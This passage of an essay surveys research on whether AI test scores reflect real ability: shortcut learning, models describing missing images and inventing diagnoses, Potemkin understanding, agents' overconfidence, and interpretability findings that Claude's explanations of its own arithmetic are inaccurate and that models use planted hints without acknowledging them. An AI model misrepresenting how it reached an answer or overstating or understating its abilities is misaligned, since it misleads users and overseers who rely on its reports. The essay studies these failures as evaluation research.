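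Suing as a group is harder for customers. In October 2026 a US appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californian Tesla buyers sue together, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers said Tesla had falsely claimed that its cars' hardware was sufficient for full self-driving. The judges held that the buyers could not show that all of them had seen the claim, although it had appeared on Tesla's website for years. They did not rule on whether the claim was true. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

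If Tesla buyers who may all have visited the same website have too little in common, people who each talked privately with a chatbot probably have less. Their chat logs record exactly what the assistant told them, so an individual claim is easier to prove than a Tesla buyer's, but few people will go to court over a missed flight.

It can also be hard to tell which seller is responsible. Boddington (2016) points out in *ESPCR Principles of Robotics* that it may be difficult to identify exactly which tasks a robot performs within a complex system. One company may train a language model, a second may give it a name and a cheerful voice, and a clinic may put it on its website to answer patients. If the chatbot falsely tells a patient that a nurse has read her message, any of the three might be at fault. And if someone downloads a free model and runs it at home, there may be no seller.

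Liability also gives companies a reason to make their assistants understate what they can do, because a company is much more likely to be sued when its assistant overstates an ability than when it understates one. Suppose an assistant reads medication labels very accurately but tells everyone that it can't read images, so a man with poor eyesight guesses which bottle is which. The false statement has deprived him of help, but he is unlikely to sue, since he will probably never find out that the assistant could have read the labels.

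All of these duties also depend on the company being able to find out what its system can do. DoNotPay could have had lawyers assess its letters, but it is much less clear what evidence a company would need before advertising that its assistant "understands" contracts. High marks on one collection of contracts might come from a shortcut that fails on the next.

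## Whether right answers show the ability they seem to show

Developers usually cite a model's score on a standard test as evidence of what it can do. But a model can get the same score by using a shortcut instead of the ability the test is meant to measure. Researchers have found this in older image classifiers and, more recently, in assistants that accept pictures.

### A tag in the corner

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older kind of program, that did very well on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. They made heatmaps, which show how much each part of a picture contributed to a classifier's decision. For pictures of horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older program's heatmaps often highlighted the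 lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag giving their source.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which made the older program much less confident that they showed a horse but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older program changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

The neural network also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips at the edges of the pictures, which came from the padding that makes each picture square. The researchers missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program sorted the heatmaps into groups.

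Language models took shortcuts too. In one common test, a model must judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. Tom McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that models trained for this test often relied on words the two sentences shared. Such a model might accept that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor". According to *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*, a model given only the second sentence still did significantly better than a program that always gave the most common answer, presumably because that sentence's wording contained clues to the answer.

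### Flaws that other programs inherit

These models learned from examples that people had labelled. Many current systems start instead with unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. Developers then build other programs on that model. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, found shortcuts in the unsupervised stage, where a single flaw can spread to every program built on the model.

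Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector on top of a model that had already learned from a large number of medical scans. The detector's accuracy, averaged over infected and uninfected patients, was 88.6%, but its performance differed between the two collections that supplied the test scans. It correctly classified every scan in the older collection, which dated from before the pandemic and so included no COVID-19 patients. In the newer, more varied collection, it wrongly flagged 40% of the uninfected patients. The researchers also examined why the underlying model treated pairs of COVID-19 scans as similar, and found that it was matching the written annotations on the scans.

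Another experiment tested a program that looks for manufacturing defects in photographs of products such as bottles and toothbrushes. The program missed 4% of the defective items at first, and 26% after the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. It had been relying partly on fine visual noise, which the better method removed. A factory could make the same change in a routine software update and have no reason to expect the program to miss more defects.

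### Answers about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) ran a simpler test on assistants that accept pictures. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as what number appears on a license plate, and sent them without any pictures. The questions covered 20 categories, from X-rays to paintings. The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

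On average, the models confidently described visual details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Another copy of GPT-5 judged the answers, counting one as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed any uncertainty.

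The wording of the request had a large effect. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat apps than through the interfaces that programmers use, but this difference disappeared when a line said that the message had one attachment. So the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary users get mirages. The results from the programmers' interfaces still matter, because a hospital's software would probably use one, and there might be nobody watching if it failed to attach a scan.

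Medical mirages were also biased towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole, 200 times each without providing the images. The model diagnosed diseases far more often than it reported normal findings or refused to answer. Its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

A mirage misrepresents how the system reached its answer, even when the answer is right. A model that never received a patient's X-ray might correctly answer that it shows pneumonia, because the question mentioned fever and a cough. But if the model also describes a white patch in the left lung, it falsely implies to the patient that the X-ray was examined.

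### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also removed the pictures from six standard tests of visual understanding, three of them medical. They define a model's mirage score on a test as its accuracy without pictures divided by its accuracy with them. A model that gets 52.5% of the questions right without pictures and 70% with them has a mirage score of 52.5 ÷ 70, or 75%. The four models they tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the pictures. The averages for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical tests were generally at the upper end.

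The score doesn't allow for lucky guesses. If each question has four options, random guessing gets 25% right, so a program that ignored the questions would score 25 ÷ 70, or 0.36, against the same 70%. On a yes-or-no test, random guessing would get 50% right and score 0.71. One of the six tests consisted entirely of yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

The score measures how well a model can do with the text alone, but not what it does when it also has the picture. A score of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that the model ignored the picture in three quarters of its right answers. A doctor who reads that an elderly smoker is coughing blood may guess the diagnosis before looking at the scan, and still look at it carefully.

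Asadi and colleagues say that for every model and test, accuracy without pictures was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their own counts for three of the tests don't fully support this:

| Test | Model | Right without pictures | Right with pictures | Mirage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 |
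| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
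| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three with pictures and the least accurate without them. On the microscopy and medical tests, pictures more than doubled its accuracy. This is hard to explain unless the model was using them.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The most extreme result came from a small text-only language model. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the ones supplied with the test.

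The comparison reflects less badly on the radiologists than it seems to, because the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the same format and the radiologists presumably hadn't. The model had learned which answers the test's makers tended to mark as correct. A radiologist could still read X-rays at another hospital, while the model would have only the wording of the questions to go on. The result does show that a very high score on this test doesn't prove that a system can see.

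Asadi and colleagues suggest cleaning a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the picture. On the three tests in the table, this left about a quarter of the questions. With pictures, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 15.4% of the remaining microscopy questions, below the roughly 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

The cleaning probably explains part of this strange result. It keeps only the questions that all three models answered wrongly from the text, so a model that still relies on the text will do worse than chance. The remaining questions may also be harder. The cleaned scores are therefore useful for comparing the models, whose ranking changed on two of the three tests, but not for estimating how well any of them can see.

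### When models know they are guessing

Test makers already looked for questions that don't need a picture by telling a model that the picture was missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out and saying nothing. GPT-5.1 did worse on all three tests when they told it to guess. On the academic test, which has 30 subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2.

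The researchers suspect that when the input suggests a picture is present, a model works differently and uses patterns in the test that it doesn't use when guessing openly. They infer this from the scores and did not look inside the model. The warning may also have just made the model more cautious. Either way, test makers who relied on open guessing will have kept some questions that a model could answer without the picture.

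In this experiment, the condition that stated the truth about the picture produced the lower score. A developer who chose between two versions of a model by test scores alone could therefore pick one that pretends over an honest one.

### Wrong pictures and blank ones

Two studies from June 2026 followed up this work. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, gave 14 models questions with unsuitable pictures. For every question with the right picture, they made three more versions, replacing the picture with a different one of the same general kind, one from another field, or a plain black image.

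The reported rate is the share of all versions that were unsuitable and that the model answered without expressing doubt. Three quarters of the versions were unsuitable, so the rate can't exceed 75%. It was 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 68.9% for Kimi-K3 and 72.6% for GPT-5.4. Dividing by three quarters shows that the models accepted about 76%, 92% and 97% of the unsuitable pictures, respectively.

Some of those answers were reasonable. If someone asks whether a chest X-ray shows a fracture and attaches another patient's chest X-ray, the model can't detect the mix-up. But only a third of the unsuitable pictures were of this kind. Even if GPT-5.4 accepted all of those, it must also have accepted about 95% of the rest, which were black images and pictures from other fields.

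The same models did much better when the researchers made them first state whether the picture was related to the question. Claude Opus 4.8 then let through about 15% of the unsuitable pictures and GPT-5.4 about 24%. So these models could often recognise an unsuitable picture, but didn't use this ability unless the prompt required it.

Miah and colleagues also built a separate detector that measures how closely parts of the picture match the question and can block the answer if the match is poor. It let through about 10% of the unsuitable pictures. On one collection of chest X-rays, its scores were no better than chance at telling the right X-ray from another. The detector checks only whether a picture suits the question, so a model could receive the right picture, pass the check, and still answer from the text.

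The other study, *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of this inside two openly available models. The researchers reworded questions slightly and ran each version with and without its picture. They looked for questions where one wording led to almost the same answer with and without the picture, while another led to a response that the picture was needed. They then trained simple classifiers to distinguish the two cases using the model's internal activity while it had the picture. On questions about medical scans, these classifiers were right 72% to 75% of the time, compared with about 60% for a classifier given only the words of the response.

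This suggests that a model may answer from the text even when given the right picture, and that its internal activity partly reveals when it does so. Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one the model answers directly from the text, and in the other it forms something like an internal image and answers from that. Removing textual clues from tests would help only with the first kind. They present this as a hypothesis, and their labels are approximate, since a model might give the same answer twice because the text and the picture both support it.

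### Diagnoses based on who is asking

In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026), a student at Carnegie Mellon University, studied what the invented diagnoses depend on by asking three models to make a diagnosis from a missing image, either a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a skin mole. For each type of image, 12 versions of the request gave the patient's age, sex and race, as in "I am a 65-year-old white man," and one gave no description. Vohra sent each version 100 times to each model, for a total of 11,700 requests.

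*CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), the university's summary, reports that the models invented a diagnosis 18% of the time, but that average doesn't describe any of the three models well. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined. GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of patient and image, and named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77% of its answers to young Black patients asking about a chest X-ray. Claude Opus 4.7 declined every time for 30 of the 36 combinations, but told the 65-year-old white man with the mole that he had melanoma in 94 of 100 runs.

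When Vohra changed "skin mole" to "skin lesion", Claude declined all 100 times. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-5.4. A hospital that tested Claude only with the word "lesion" would have concluded that it handled missing skin pictures perfectly.

The models had to fill in a form with separate spaces for a diagnosis and an explanation. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that there was no picture but still named a disease as the diagnosis. A person reading the whole answer might not be misled, but a records system that copied only the diagnosis would record the disease without noting that the picture was missing.

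Melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans, so the models may have been repeating real statistics, biases in their training data, or both. Vohra can't tell which. But such statistics could only justify suggesting that someone see a dermatologist, not diagnosing a mole that nobody has examined.

The experiment's setup also encouraged mistakes. Every request falsely stated that one image was attached, and Claude ran without extended reasoning. The rates therefore show what can happen when software wrongly reports an attachment, but not how often it happens in clinics.

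### Definitions without use

Missing pictures are a special case because the model plainly hasn't seen something. It is harder to tell whether a model understands an idea. Teachers often test a student's understanding by asking for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and might not work for models.

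"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that returns 1 if an example is valid under that interpretation and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out all of the usual mistakes. A keystone set *S* is a smallest set of questions that does this. If a person's interpretation *f* agrees with *f\** on every question in *S*, then *f* must equal *f\**.

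A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if its interpretation matches the correct one on every question in a test but differs from it elsewhere. The name refers to the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam written for people is therefore a sound test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this form in only two ways. They think the middle line has eight syllables, or they think any three-line poem is a haiku. Asking for a definition would expose both mistakes, so a person who defines a haiku correctly can be trusted to recognise one. But a model might give the same definition and still accept a poem with six syllables in its last line if the poem mentions a frog, a mistake no teacher would think to test for because people don't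 make it.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model failed to use a concept that it had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
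| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce a new example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is on a different scale from the other two. Random answers to yes-or-no questions are wrong half the time, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make random guessing equal 1. A rate of 0.55 means that the models were right 72.5% of the time. A reader who missed this adjustment would wrongly conclude that the models were worse at recognising an example than at writing one.

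In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it answered correctly that it didn't. In a separate test of this kind of inconsistency, GPT-4o disagreed with its own examples about 32% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI's o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time.

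An explanation is one of the strongest signs of ability that an assistant gives. Someone who gets an excellent explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what it has already cost, will probably trust the assistant to find the fallacy in a business plan, but with these models that trust would often have been misplaced.

### Knowing a fact and not using it

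A model can also have the right information but answer by a shortcut. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare things by size, such as which of two rivers is longer. They separately asked the same models for each river's length, to check whether a model's choice agreed with its own figures.

The models' comparisons often didn't match the figures they gave. The ten models tested had between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes them small by current standards. All of them would have made better comparisons by using their own figures. Suppose a model says that one river is 900 kilometres long and another is 600, but names the second when asked which is longer. The model has the facts it needs, but its answer is based on something else.

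Lehmann and colleagues identified three influences: which item came first in the question, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". These are hard to separate from real knowledge, since people have heard of Mount Everest because it is the tallest mountain. So the researchers selected questions in which the more famous item was the larger one only half the time. They balanced the other two influences in the same way, along with whether the model's own figures were right.

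The order of the items had the largest effect. One small model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Fame had a smaller effect, with right answers roughly 10% to 25% more likely when the more famous item was also the larger one. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these influences predicted the model's choice better than the model's own figures for the items did.

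The larger models relied more on their figures, especially when the figures were accurate. This explains why two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters made worse comparisons than some much bigger ones, even though their figures were more accurate. Models of all sizes used their figures more consistently when they could write out their reasoning first.

Displayed reasoning can therefore change how a model reaches an answer, which is a point in its favour. But this also means test results for a model that writes out its reasoning may not hold for a faster version that doesn't.

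### Bad tests, uneven people and old models

One reply to the mirage results is that they are mainly evidence against the tests, because a question about an X-ray is badly written if a model can answer it without the X-ray. This seems largely right about the scores. Many medical questions describe the patient, and it is sensible to use that description. Some questions may also have leaked into the training data. Telling Gemini 3 Pro which test it was taking raised its accuracy without pictures, which suggests that it had learned something about those particular tests.

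The reply doesn't excuse the descriptions. A badly written question may let a model guess correctly that the answer is pneumonia, but it doesn't make the model claim to see a white patch. The reply doesn't help the seller either, because a high score on a test that can't distinguish seeing from guessing is not good evidence for the advertised claim that a product can read X-rays.

Another reply is that human understanding is uneven too. A psychology student can define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still sit through a film she dislikes because she paid for the ticket. People probably also assume that a famous city is larger than an obscure one. Mancoridis and colleagues answer that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than results from people who did the same tasks, so it is unclear how much of the 40% is peculiar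 to models. When they credited a model with a concept only if it had used the concept correctly several times as well as defined it, its later answers were only modestly better.

Comparing a system with people is less useful than it might seem for deciding whether to rely on it. An assistant that made as many mistakes as a person, but on different questions, would still mislead anyone who expected it to fail where a person would.

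The third reply is that the models are out of date. This is a serious objection to the Potemkin figures, since companies replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet long ago. o3-mini, which reasons before answering, had a low rate of inconsistency, which suggests that some of the problem was already disappearing. But DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, did no better than the other models at using the concepts it had defined.

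The evidence on mirages is more recent and more mixed. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes produced more mirages than older ones, and GPT-5.4 still accepted nearly every unsuitable picture in the June study. But Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always declined in Vohra's experiment, although Gemini 3 Pro had often invented diagnoses in response to a very similar request. That may be a real improvement, or the model may have been prompted to check because Vohra's form included a question about whether an image was present.

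Companies have since released more capable models, and these rates may not apply to them. A more capable model may have less need to guess because it sees pictures better, but it may also be able to guess more answers from the text. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when a picture is missing, which would stop the false descriptions but wouldn't show that the model uses the pictures it does receive.

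### A test that separates the two

Leaving something out shows what a model can do without it. To find out what the model uses when everything is present, a tester has to change the evidence and the suspected cue independently. For the horse classifier this takes four kinds of picture:

| Picture | Answer from a program that recognises horses | Answer from a program that reads the tag |
|---|---|---|
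| Horse with the tag | Horse | Horse |
| Horse without the tag | Horse | Not a horse |
| Car with the tag | Not a horse | Horse |
| Car without the tag | Not a horse | Not a horse |

Only the cases in the middle two rows, where the cue and the evidence disagree, can distinguish the programs. The same was true of the hospital's red-bordered letters.

To check whether an assistant uses the X-rays it is given, a tester could write 200 yes-or-no questions and ask each one, in the same words, about two X-rays, one for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. A model that ignored the X-rays and always answered from the text would give the same answer both times, so it would get exactly half of the answers right but never both answers to the same question. Random guessing would get both right for about 50 questions. A model that was right about 90% of the X-rays, with its mistakes scattered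 at random, would get both right for about 162.

The tester should therefore count complete pairs. The two X-rays in each pair should come from the same hospital and carry the same kinds of written annotation. Otherwise a model could pass by reading the annotations, as the COVID-19 detector did. It would help to add some questions with no X-ray or the wrong one, to see whether the model's answers mention the error. It would also help to repeat these questions in different words, since changing "mole" to "lesion" was enough to hide the problem in Claude.

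The same approach works for ideas and facts. To test whether a model understands haiku, someone could add or remove one syllable in real haiku while keeping the imagery the same. To test whether it compares rivers by length, they could pair famous short rivers with obscure long ones and ask which river in each pair is longer, naming them in both orders.

All of these tests depend on the tester suspecting the right cue. Nobody had suspected the blue padding around the aeroplanes until a program grouped the heatmaps. Methods like that can suggest what to change next. Lehmann and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their balanced questions, which protect only against the cues they measured.

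## Whether a system can report its own abilities accurately

Most users can't build test cases that separate an ability from a shortcut, but they can ask a system how sure it is or how it reached its answer. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the system's reports are.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. A well-calibrated assistant completes about 70 of every 100 tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is how well its stated confidence separates the tasks it will complete from those it will fail. An assistant can have either without the other. Suppose three assistants each attempt 100 tasks and complete 50:

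| Assistant | Confidence on the 50 tasks it completes | Confidence on the 50 tasks it fails | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Perfect | None |
| B | 95% | 85% | 40 points too high on average | Perfect |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40 points too high on average | None |

Assistant A doesn't exaggerate, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which tasks to give it. Assistant B exaggerates as much as Assistant C. However, someone with a record of B's results could learn to give it only the tasks on which it reports 95% confidence, and would then see no failures. A user without that record would probably think a task with 85% confidence was fairly safe.

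Researchers usually score discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Assistant B scores 1, while A and C score 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Predicting success

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked GPT, Claude and Llama models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at discriminating between tasks they would solve and tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where both calibration and discrimination seemed to be improving.

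In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to fulfil each contract, so accepting all nine would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour after failures and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, although it got no better at telling which ones it could fulfil. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their own chances of success, so the problem was mainly that those estimates were too high.

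Experience within a task didn't reliably help either. When models re-estimated their chances of success after every step of a longer programming task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on. Only four of the ten models tested got significantly better, from start to end, at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks, which required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after reading the finished code:

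| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code seems to have made the models slightly worse at telling successes from failures, though with 100 tasks the difference for any one model could be chance. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. After reading plausible code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

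Overconfidence of this size can reverse a decision. Suppose someone offers Gemini 3 Pro a typical task from this set on the terms of the contracts, gaining 1 for a success and losing 1 for a failure. At the predicted success rate of 77%, the task has an expected value of 0.77 − 0.23 = +0.54. At the actual rate of 22%, the expected value is 0.22 − 0.78 = −0.56. If a failure lost 10 instead, perhaps because it deleted customers' records, the task would be worth attempting only if the chance of success was above 10 in 11, or about 91%.

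Kaddour and colleagues got better estimates by telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the success rate among predictions made with about that confidence. But the instruction lowered GPT's confidence about equally on good and bad code. A simple statistical correction based on past results reduced the error to 0.01 without a search for bugs. The correction couldn't make the model better at telling good code from bad, so the corrected model would be much like Assistant A. When told to look for bugs, Claude and Gemini lowered their confidence more on bad code, as a user would want, but these differences could be due to chance.

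Asking several models gives little protection against wrong predictions. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed beforehand on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Small and large models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models that can run on a consumer device, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. The tasks involved typing commands into a computer, for example to repair software or manage a service. On the easier of two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, all three overestimates grew by two or three points, because the models lowered their predictions by less than their success rates fell.

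Two systems could state the same chance of success but have very different success rates. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88%. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did.

Suvarna and colleagues also report Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. On the easier set, the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, so they would have done better by saying 50% every time. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, which is no better than the score of about 0.20 it would have received for stating its overall success rate, about 73%, on every attempt.

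The small models were also worse at recognising success afterward. When each model chose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, GLM-5.2 picked a successful one for 64.6% of the easier tasks and Qwen3.5-9B for 54.2%. Random choice would have picked a successful attempt for 42% of these tasks, and a perfect judge for 85%.

The comparison includes only one large model, and companies have since replaced several of the models in the earlier studies. Newer models complete more tasks, which would reduce overconfidence even if their predictions stayed the same, but wouldn't by itself make them better at telling which tasks they will complete.

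### Training on results

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking tasks, but not as a probability until someone had corrected it using past results. The paper suggests that agents tend to justify an action they have committed to rather than criticise it.

Developers can also train the agent itself to estimate its chance of success. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to state, at every step of a simulated household task, its chance of eventually completing the task. Part of its reward for each step was 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Exaggerating lowers the agent's average reward under this rule. If its true chance is 30%, it receives 0.79 on average for stating 30% and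 0.43 for stating 90%.

The training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making it worse at the tasks. From the first step, the agent could identify many of the tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It seems to have learned which tasks are hard for it, rather than how to notice that something has gone wrong. Its warnings would help someone choose which tasks to delegate, but would be less useful for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

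### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check a system's stated probabilities against results, but to check its account of its method, they need evidence about what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers got some of this evidence. They identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced how these patterns influenced one another and the model's answer.

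When the model added 36 and 59, two paths ran in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other computed its last digit exactly. Suppose the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97. Six and nine make fifteen, so the sum must end in 5, and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the one, and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating internally. If so, it learned the two separately, and its explanation would not necessarily match its calculation.

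The model's explanation could mislead someone about harder sums, even if, on the results view, this mismatch hardly matters when the sum is right. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas a rough estimate and a last digit would leave the middle digits of a long sum uncertain. A user who believed that the model carries might trust it with twenty-digit numbers.

In another case, the researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate without a tool. It claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward, inventing intermediate steps that led to the hinted result. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, it did use the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it said.

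The evidence about the cosine is weaker than that about the sum, where the researchers found a process different from the one Claude described. They didn't find the process Claude claimed to use for the cosine, but it could have happened in a part of the computation their method doesn't capture. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may come from the tools rather than the model. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of human work, so nobody could check an assistant's everyday explanations this way.

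Experiments that change the input take fewer resources. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their displayed reasoning. In another experiment, a model saw examples in which the first option was always right and began to favour the first option.

### Can a model observe its own states?

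Claude's mistake about carrying doesn't prove that models can never observe what happens inside them. People can also be wrong about why they chose a pair of stockings and right about having a headache. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets out four criteria for a model's report about its own internal state:

1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been.
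3. The model doesn't infer the state from what it has already written.
4. The model internally registers that it is in the state, instead of just putting the state into words.

When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) found that the model had actually combined two parallel calculations, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. "Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models" (2025) sets out criteria for introspection, including that a model's description of its internal state be accurate and that the description causally depend on that state. Claude's explanation of its addition fails the accuracy criterion. A model that correctly calls itself a language model, but only because it was trained to say so, meets that criterion but fails the causal one.

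Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models could notice changes made to their internal activity. Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by recording a model's activity just before it answered a request to talk about dust, then subtracting the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report one before mentioning the word, and then identify the word.

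Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey made the injection at the most effective strength and place in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain the result. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

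In a further experiment, Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests the model was checking something about its own earlier state, not only whether the word fitted.

Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that a model may invent other details, such as how an injected thought feels. The experiments also provide only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

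### Noticing that something is unusual

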